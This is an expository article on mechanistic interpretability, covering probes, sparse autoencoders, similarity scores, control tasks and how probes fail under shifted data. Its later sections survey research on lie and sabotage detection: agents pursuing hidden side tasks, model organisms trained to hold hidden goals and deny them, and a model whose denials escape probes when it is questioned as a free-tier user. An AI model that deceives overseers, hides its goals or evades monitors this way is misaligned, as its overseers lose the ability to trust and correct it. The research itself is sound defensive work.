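# Relating Opaque Variables Inside a Model to Variables We Understand

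## What it means to relate variables without understanding them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a person wrote. Anyone with full access to the network can record or overwrite any number it computes between input and output, but very few of those numbers have a known meaning. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what they mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *mechanistic interpretability* for the part of the field that examines a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

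Investigators are far from a complete account of any large model, but they can try to relate the variables inside it to quantities people understand. A *known variable* is a quantity that people understand and can label on at least some cases, such as whether a review is favourable, how many objects a picture contains, or the sum of two numbers. The model also contains many *opaque variables*, which an investigator can measure and set without knowing what they mean. The investigator can then ask which opaque variable resembles the known one, whether that opaque variable causes an outcome such as the model's answer, and what the outcome would become if someone changed the variable by a given amount. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and many mistakes in the subject come from assuming that it does.

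### The parts of a network

A network processes its input in a sequence of *layers*. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones, mostly by weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear step. Each position in a layer is a *neuron* or unit, and the number it holds for a particular input is its *activation*. The variables here are activations because they change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

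A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its results to that list instead of replacing it. To locate an opaque variable in such a model, we therefore need to specify a layer, a token position and some part of the list.

The single neuron is the obvious candidate for a variable, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. Researchers therefore also work with *directions*, which are weighted combinations of units, w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + wd·hd. A direction yields one number per input, so it counts as one variable. A single neuron is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. A space with d neurons has room for far more than d directions that barely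 interfere with one another. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks use such directions to encode more variables than they have neurons. Barez and colleagues consider this hypothesis not yet established for large language models.

One way to find directions without choosing them by hand is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises

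‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises bad rebuilding and the second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each direction in the decoder is an *SAE feature*. No human label enters the training, so the features arrive without names, and Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that nothing guarantees that the concept an investigator wants will be among them.

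An *intervention* sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. This differs from finding an input that gives the variable that value, because a new input also changes many other things.

### A network with three hidden units

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It has three hidden units: h1 = a + b, h2 = a + b and h3 = c. The output is h1 + h3. The known variable is s = a + b. The investigator cannot see the network's formulas and can use only measurements and interventions.

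On the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6 and all three hidden units hold 3, because 1 + 2 happens to equal 3. This input alone gives no reason to prefer one unit over another. On the input (4, 5, 6), h1 and h2 both hold 9 while h3 holds 6, which is a reason to prefer h1 and h2 over h3. Resemblance depends on how a variable behaves over many inputs, and h1 and h2 equal s exactly on all inputs. Because h1 and h2 never differ, measurement can't distinguish them, but interventions on the run with (1, 2, 3) can.

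| Intervention | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set h1 to 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Set h2 to 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Set h3 to 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

So h1 and h2 resemble the known sum equally, but of the two, only h1 causes the output. The variable h3 also causes the output, though it doesn't resemble the sum. Setting h1 to any value v makes the output v + c, while setting h2 to any value leaves the output unchanged.

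The last row of the table is also consistent with the wrong belief that h3 holds the sum of the first two numbers. An investigator who believed this would predict an output of 9 + 3 = 12 after setting h3 to 9, and the output is 12. A better test is activation patching, which copies a value from another run. On (4, 5, 6), h3 holds 6. If h3 held the sum, copying its value into the run on (1, 2, 3) should give (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The actual output is 3 + 6 = 9, so the belief is wrong. Copying h1 from the same run gives 9 + 3 = 12, as expected if h1 holds the sum.

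An effect along a direction is not evidence that every unit in the direction matters. For example, the average of h1 and h2 is a direction, and it equals the sum on every input. Adding 6 to both units raises this average from 3 to 9 and the output from 6 to 12, but h2 contributes nothing to the change in the output.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, a network for the same addition task with hidden units i + j, i + j + k and k. The output copies the i + j + k unit and does not depend on the other two. A probe, a small model that learns to predict a known variable from activations, recovers i + j perfectly from a unit that has no effect on the output.

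### Three senses of resemblance

The claim that h1 "resembles" the sum can mean three different things. The toy network satisfies all three, which makes them hard to tell apart, but two more units will help show the differences. Let the inputs be digits, so that the sum runs from 0 to 18.

An opaque variable *carries the same information* as a known one if somebody who saw only the opaque value could work out the known one. Formally, if h(x) is the opaque value on input x and s(x) is the known one, there is a function g such that g(h(x)) = s(x) for every x. For example, a unit h4 might hold an arbitrary code number for each sum: 512 for 0, 7 for 1, 88 for 2, and so on without repetition. Anyone with the codebook can recover the sum from h4 without error, but the recovery depends heavily on the codebook. If g can be as complicated as one likes, we learn little about the network from its success.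 In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) therefore require g to belong to a class of simple functions that the investigator picks beforehand, such as linear ones.

An opaque variable *stands in the same pattern of relations* as a known one if inputs that are close together on the known variable are also close together on the opaque one, and inputs that are far apart on the known variable are also far apart on the opaque one. The unit h4 fails this test because its codes for 0 and 1 are 505 apart, while its codes for 1 and 2 are only 81 apart. A unit h5 = 20 − (a + b) passes because the distance between any two inputs is the same on h5 as on the sum. But a 9 in h5 stands for a sum of 11, so the distances alone don't determine which h5 value stands for which sum. An advantage of this sense is that it requires no labels inside the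 model. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that researchers can establish that one representation is closer to a second than to a third before knowing what any of them represents.

A variable *plays the same causal role* as a variable in an algorithm people understand if intervening on it has the same effects as the matching intervention in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues make this precise. Here the algorithm first computes s and then adds c. Replacing the value of s with its value on another input (a′, b′, c′) makes the algorithm return a′ + b′ + c. An opaque variable plays the role of s if the same replacement in the network gives the same result for every pair of inputs. The unit h1 meets this condition. Replacing h2 leaves the output at a + b + c, and replacing h3 gives a + b + c′, so h3 plays the role of c. In *Mechanistic Interpretability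 Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since an effect on the output establishes only relevance. In the table above, h1 and h3 have effects of exactly the same size but play different roles.

These separations also occur in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping the object tokens' activations changed predictions, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. So the networks contained counterparts of both h2 and h3, at the same token positions but in different layers.

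The pattern extends to harder tasks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read many task variables from the activations of a model that solves Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but removing the corresponding directions had effects that were weak or comparable to those of random controls. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials that a language model got wrong. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance, so the model had not lost the answer by then. This is weaker evidence that the model didn't use the information, because the information could have pushed the model towards the right answer and been outweighed. Only an intervention could distinguish the two cases.

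### Why anyone wants partial answers

Being able to inspect every multiplication in a network doesn't tell us what its variables mean, so it can make sense to study how they relate before knowing what they are. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, note that researchers already have the exact computation of every network they study, and that nobody considers this sufficient. They compare this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose entire wiring neuroscientists have mapped without gaining a meaningful understanding of the animal.

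Fuller explanations are also hard to get in practice. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for tracing a computation through a model explain why it produced one particular token, whereas the behaviours people care about unfold over many tokens. Even when such a method finds a mechanism, it is hard to tell whether other mechanisms contribute to the same behaviour.

Many uses need less. An alarm for deception needs a variable that tracks deception reliably in future cases, and altering a behaviour needs a variable whose change has a predictable effect. Li and colleagues describe an early success of this kind, the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation followed the sentiment of the text. When the researchers held it at zero, the network wrote negative continuations,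 and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron does not determine which character comes next, and the finding explains little of how the network writes, but we can still use it to answer all three questions about sentiment, at least roughly.

Barez and colleagues stress that even a causally tested mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model or task may fail in another. We can therefore trust a partial answer only within the range of cases on which someone has checked it.

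### Will a model's concepts match people's?

The approach assumes that the model contains something that resembles the known variable. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this will be true of advanced models. Their disagreement is about *concepts*, which Barez and colleagues define as distinct, reusable units of information identifiable across different contexts. Under this definition, a concept need not have a natural human description.

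The optimistic position rests on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the structure of the world leads very different minds to roughly the same concepts. According to AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?*, if this is true then nothing fundamental prevents people from interpreting even a superintelligent system. In the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate faithfully into the internal terms of a strong AI, and puts perhaps 10–20% probability on the opposite view.

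Wentworth attributes that opposite view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for expecting AI to end in catastrophe, who in 2022 called the thinking of such systems "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a reply under Wentworth's essay, Yudkowsky takes a more graded view, expecting a fair amount of overlap in concepts used purely to predict the natural world, so that an AI might well have distinct thoughts about electrons. The overlap should be smaller for concepts that concern possible actions, and smaller still for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. Yudkowsky gives the example of "easy to understand", a notion that a system with nothing like human effort may not have. Yudkowsky also counts human values among these reflective concepts, so the AI's concepts would diverge from ours where divergence does the most damage.

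Hewitt and colleagues have a similar worry for a different reason. They argue that the gap could narrow only while machines were approaching human performance and that superhuman systems will widen it again, so they reject the argument that it will close as models improve. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and may have reflected a general pattern that people still have not identified.

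However, people may still be able to learn concepts that are foreign to them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that do not appear in human games, and gave examples of them to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four played better afterwards than at baseline. This is encouraging, but the procedure kept only concepts that another AI agent could learn, so it cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts a person would be unable to learn.

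Comparisons of representations also support the optimistic side. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) argues that people and models both form concepts keyed to a shared world, even when they learn from different languages. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the "Platonic" hypothesis, that increasingly capable models approach a single common representation. How far this holds is unsettled. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found little global agreement after correcting the measurements for the models' width and depth, though models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found agreement beyond close neighbours when comparing relations instead of exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may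 have removed the global agreement. Even if two models do converge, they could converge on a distinction that no person has a concept for, as Pierucci and colleagues observe.

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a counting argument for foreign concepts. If part of a network has N possible states, there are 2^N ways to divide those states in two. For a thousand states, that is about 10^301, far more than anyone could describe. This shows that indescribable distinctions are possible, though they acknowledge that most are arbitrary and that no trained model uses them. Their stronger argument is that probes need labels and labels come from people, so we would expect the literature to be full of familiar concepts whether or not models also contain unfamiliar ones. If a concept has no human counterpart, an investigator has no good way to say which known variable it resembles, but could still locate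 it, measure its relations to other variables and record what happens when it changes.

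## Finding internal variables that carry a known one

To find an internal variable that carries a known one, an investigator runs the model on inputs that people have labelled for the known variable, records the activations, and looks for the unit or direction whose values best match the labels. The investigator then tests that unit or direction on labelled inputs that were not used in the search. If it still matches the labels, it carries the information, but only interventions can show whether the model uses it.

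### Searching with labelled cases

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports this search for 113 yes-or-no variables, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. The researchers ran the language model Gemma-2-9B on every example and recorded the activations at the final token, when the model has processed the whole text. They fitted candidates on one part of each dataset, chose the one with the best validation score, and measured its performance on a test part that averaged 1,945 examples.

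The test part is necessary because a search over many candidates finds good matches by luck. Suppose an investigator has 20 labelled inputs and 16,384 units that each fire at random on half of all inputs. On average, about 21 units will match at least 17 of the 20 labels. The best will match about 90% of the labels, but it will be right only half the time on new inputs. Luck can also inflate the result when researchers try many methods and report whichever does best on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the method before looking at its test score.

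### Neurons, directions and SAE features

Neurons are the cheapest candidates because they need no training and a layer has only a few thousand of them, but a polysemantic neuron will also fire on unrelated things. A direction can combine many weak signals. Since there are infinitely many directions, the investigator can't score each one and has to fit one to the labels instead, which is what a *linear probe* does. For a yes-or-no variable, the probe is a logistic regression on the activations h:

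p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The weights w define the direction, b is a constant, and p(h) is the predicted probability that the answer is yes. Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over n labelled cases, usually with a penalty on large weights:

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))] + λ‖w‖².

Here yᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each case adds minus the logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label, so a confident mistake adds a large amount. The network's own weights stay fixed.

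A large probe weight on a unit does not mean that the unit carries the known variable. Suppose h1 = s + n and h2 = n, where s is the known variable and n is unrelated noise. The probe can recover s exactly by computing h1 − h2, which gives the two units weights of equal size even though h2 alone carries no information about s.

SAE features are directions, but they form a finite list, so an investigator can score them one by one. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether using these features in probes helps. For each variable, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They then added these SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods. The SAE probes had the best validation score for only 14 of the 113 variables, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. The SAE probes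 also did not help when examples were few, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

An earlier study reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage when they let the SAE probes use every token but the ordinary probes only the last one, with the SAE probes doing better on 19.6% of datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens. They also cite a study in which SAE features separated geographic facts less well than single neurons did.

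The features are easier to inspect than a probe. One of them fired on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. In many of these mismatches the label was wrong, and three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 by vote. But an ordinary logistic regression also led to the discovery that many labels were wrong.

Another difficulty is that SAE features depend on the random seed used to set the SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only this seed. Because an SAE's features come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing between the features of two SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and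 matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (parallel directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Two SAEs shared 42% of their features on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions, so a single SAE probably misses variables that another would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model with a smaller SAE. The unstable features fired rarely, mostly on word fragments, punctuation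 and the like, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction. Although these features rarely reappeared individually, together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. Different SAEs seem to divide the same subspace along different axes, so a known variable in that subspace could have a stable direction but no stable feature.

The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries of z. SAEs trained with the penalty λ‖z‖₁ had fewer than 1% unstable features, but rebuilt the activations less accurately at comparable sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the features were stable, yet automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and training a second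 SAE from another seed is a better check.

### Choosing a similarity score

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a single formula covers most methods for naming neurons. Let f(x) be the activation on input x, and let c(x) be the probability that a concept is present in x. A score sim(f, c) measures how well the two agree, and the method returns

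ĉ = argmax sim(f, c) over all concepts c in a list C.

The function f can be a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature. An investigator who starts from a known variable uses the formula the other way round, holding c fixed and searching over f. Common choices of score include the following, where "fires" means that the activation exceeds a threshold:

- *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the unit fires exactly when the concept is present.
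- *Precision* is the share of the unit's firings on which the concept is present.
- *Recall* is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit fires.
- *Overlap*, or intersection over union (IoU), is the number of inputs where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.
- *Correlation* is the covariance of f and c divided by the product of their standard deviations.
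- *AUROC* is the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher activation than a random input without it, counting ties as half. It needs no threshold, and chance is 0.5.

These scores often agree when a concept is common, but they can disagree completely when it is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs contain the concept. Unit A has the proportions that Yan and colleagues use to simulate a rare concept, while B and C are hypothetical alternatives.

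| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, concept present | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| Fires, concept absent | 4,910 | 10 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 95.08% | **99.89%** | 99.88% |
| Recall | **0.90** | 0 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | **0.93** | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.018 | 0 | **0.43** |
| Overlap (IoU) | 0.018 | 0 | **0.33** |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 0.00 | **0.51** |

Unit B has the highest accuracy even though it never fires on the concept, because not firing is correct for nearly every input. Unit A has the best recall and AUROC, but the concept is absent 98% of the times it fires. Unit C has the best precision, overlap and correlation, but it misses 40 of the 100 cases where the concept is present. Unit A could be a useful first filter if somebody checks everything it flags, but Unit C is the better candidate for a unit that represents the concept.

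A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

### How far a sample can be trusted

An investigator sees only a sample of inputs, so the measured score differs from the true one. Yan and colleagues prove a limit on this error that holds for every concept on the list at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

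|measured sim(f, c) − true sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every c in C,

where |C| is the number of concepts and r depends on the score. For n inputs, of which a share ρ contain the concept,

r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) for accuracy, and

r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)) for AUROC.

So the concept with the best measured score is at most 2r worse than the truly best concept on the list. The proof bounds the chance of a large error for each concept and then adds up these chances, which is why δ is divided by |C|. The same argument works for one concept and a fixed list of units.

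Searching a longer list of candidates widens the limit slightly, because the limit depends on the list's length only through a logarithm. At δ = 0.05, going from 1,000 candidates to a million widens it by about 29%. The concept's rarity matters much more for AUROC. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.023 for accuracy. For AUROC, it is 0.046 if half the inputs contain the concept, but 0.73 if one in a thousand does, which guarantees nothing. Bringing that down to 0.05 would take about 2.1 million inputs, or about 8,500 if half of them contained the concept. Collecting more positive cases is therefore far more efficient than collecting more data of the same kind, though precision measured on such a mixture will be higher than in ordinary use.

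In simulations, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy had the smallest sampling error for both common and rare concepts. For rare concepts, AUROC and recall had much larger sampling errors than precision and overlap. Accuracy is still a poor score for a rare concept because, as unit B shows, even a precise estimate of it provides very little information.

The theorem assumes a finite list of candidates and a random sample from the inputs that matter. A probe fitted to the sample doesn't come from a finite list, so the limit applies to it only on held-out data. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs of a different kind.

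Yan and colleagues add a test of whether the answer depends on which inputs were sampled. They draw 100 new samples from the original one, with replacement, and repeat the search on each. They then report the most frequent answers that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If this takes six concepts instead of one, the investigator should not report only the most frequent one.

### When the probe learns the task itself

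A probe can succeed on new data and still reveal little about the model. If the activations identify each word, a flexible enough probe can memorise which words are nouns, even if the model does not represent the difference between nouns and verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. A *control task* keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels, but gives each word a label at random and uses it wherever the word occurs. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared probes that label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model:

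| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost anything. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

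*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, which makes the task nothing like natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where the test seems to give the wrong answer. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels, making it the least selective of the probes compared, but other evidence in the paper pointed the opposite way. Selectivity is useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations, but it does not directly measure what a model represents.

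The random labels also have to preserve the shortcut that the investigator is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Patches from early positions worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The study therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

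Another way to rule out memorisation is to withhold the labels of interest. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a probe only on whether a phrase was a named entity, but let it use 32 unlabelled classes to decide. Any further distinction had to come from the activations. With ELMo, the probe separated people from other entities, while with the language model BERT it grouped people with countries and nationalities. With both models, it put small numbers, up to about seven, in a different class from larger ones, a distinction the standard labels do not make.

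### When the variable is a correlated concept

Even a selective probe may detect something that merely accompanies the known variable in the data. One SAE feature in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Looking at which tokens activated the feature most strongly in unrelated text revealed the problem, and the same check can be applied to a probe. Testing on held-out data from the same source would not have revealed it, because that data contains the same coincidence.

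A more systematic check uses data in which the known variable and its companion have opposite values. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight linear probes from earlier work on truth and deception. In one test, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer came in round brackets and a false one in square brackets, so a probe that tracked obedience to instructions would mistake the false answer for the true one. In other tests, the false answer was more probable or matched the belief of a character the model was playing. Every probe failed at least one test.

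Their own linear probe passed all three tests after training on simple facts that included answers conflicting with instructions. This suggests that the models' activations did represent truth linearly, and that the earlier failures came from the training data. But such tests cover only the correlated variables that somebody has thought of, and they don't help when a probe tracks what people would believe, since that matches the truth wherever people can check.

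Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar problem in mislabelled cases. The dataset contained answers from models instructed either to be honest or to lie. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer. The probe detected these correct answers almost as well as the successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively on the largest model. It had evidently learned to detect the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the lie itself.

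### When the data change

Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature responded more to the English phrase than to any translation, and did not respond to the French one at all. It was a good match for a narrower variable than its label suggested.

Kumar measured this kind of loss for deception in four sizes of the Gemma 3 model. On data like the training data, linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. When Kumar told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's, the probes' average AUROC on the largest model fell to 0.485, no better than guessing. Probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. A probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, so it usually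 rated honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

Training on four of the styles raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.983, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the entire collapse. That conclusion is too strong, because the new probes also read a different layer, where a probe trained without any added styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Varied training data accounts for only 0.062 of the improvement, and the change of layer probably explains much of the rest. To learn how far a probe can be trusted, an investigator should hold out entire styles, languages or topics, because randomly chosen examples resemble the training data too closely.

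### Neurons that respond to an absence

So far, we have matched active units to concepts that are present, but a neuron can also fire because a concept is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs something else to excite it and a negative weight from units that detect the concept. For example, a neuron might be excited by the features of an Irish setter and inhibited by a spaniel's snout.

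Ordinary searches easily miss neurons that a concept suppresses. If setters activate a neuron and spaniels suppress it, the list of inputs that activate it most will show plenty of setters and no spaniels, which gives no hint that spaniels matter. Many networks also replace negative values with zero before passing them on, so a strongly suppressed neuron looks the same as an idle one. A neuron that fires whenever the concept is absent will have an AUROC well below 0.5, which is as informative as one well above it. But the setter neuron is inactive on pictures of cars whether or not they include a spaniel, so its AUROC for spaniels over a broad set of pictures could be close to chance.

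Hesse and colleagues recommend looking at the inputs that give a neuron its *lowest* value, measured before negative values become zero. They tested this on three image classifiers. For each unit in the final layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch from its least activating images into a corner. In VGG19, this patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while a random patch lowered it only to 2.68. The other two networks showed the same pattern, though the effect was smaller in a vision transformer. Units that respond to one breed of dog often seemed to encode the absence of a similar breed.

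Correcting a model's use of a variable can leave a fault in place if the model also encodes the variable's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers of skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion appeared beside a coloured patch and no malignant one did. When they corrected one classifier so that it no longer used a patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, its accuracy on images without patches rose from 51% to 77%. But it still used a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, so when they added patches to malignant images, it classified only 17% of them correctly. Correcting both uses raised accuracy to 81% on images without patches and 43% on malignant images with patches.

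### Probes for lies and sabotage

Deception is hard for all these checks because the label depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, narrow the target to statements that a model believes are false. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Half contain a falsehood that the transcript itself exposes, for instance by showing that a tool returned a different result. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The full training set for the probes had 152,980 transcripts.

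They then tested the probes on AI agents working through long tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to pursue a hidden second task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". They counted steps before the agent turned to the hidden task as innocent. This is a good design choice because a probe that detected only the instruction, like Kumar's, would raise false alarms on those steps.

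On the test environment SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. The difference was larger when false alarms had to be rare. At a 1% false alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using Kimi K3. However, the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, so the rates could differ in real use.

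Linear probes did about as well as more complex ones on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, linear probes reached 0.89, while probes that combined many layers and tokens reached 0.98. The more complex probes may be better at detecting lies, but they do not identify a single direction that an investigator could call the model's variable for lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also examined eight *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault. These eight had a hidden goal and denied it when asked. The probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs above 0.90 for five of the eight, but only 0.63 for the worst. A much simpler baseline, which compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

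Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built seven of those eight organisms and came to a more pessimistic conclusion in *Did you lie?*. When models lied because a prompt told them to, the probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81–0.85. On 13 organisms trained to lie, these fell to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results, but the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable because balanced accuracy requires a threshold and AUROC does not. They also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, which may have removed the hardest cases.

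The eighth organism was trained to recommend a particular cloud provider to business customers only, and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of its denials when the prompt said the user was a business customer but only 2% when it said the user was on the free tier, so an auditor who questioned it only as a free user would have found almost nothing. The model was denying the same goal in both cases, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users.

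## Matching variables by their pattern of relations

The searches described so far need people to label inputs for the known variable. With few or no labels, an investigator can sometimes match opaque items to known ones by comparing how the items in each system relate to one another. An item can be an input, a concept or a single value of a variable. The matches can then serve as labels for an ordinary probe.

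### A match between three items

Suppose three known items lie at distances A–B = 1, B–C = 2 and A–C = 3. Three unlabelled items inside a model lie at distances p–q = 2, q–r = 1 and p–r = 3. Each system has only one distance of 3, so A and C must match p and r in some order, which leaves q for B. Since A is 1 away from B and r is 1 away from q, A matches r and C matches p.

Scoring all six possible matches gives the same answer. The mismatch in the table is the sum of the squared differences between each known distance (1, 2 or 3) and the distance between the corresponding matched items.

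| A, B and C matched to | A–B, B–C and A–C become | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| r, q, p | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| p, q, r | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| q, r, p | 1, 3, 2 | 2 |
| p, r, q | 3, 1, 2 | 6 |
| q, p, r | 2, 3, 1 | 6 |
| r, p, q | 3, 2, 1 | 8 |

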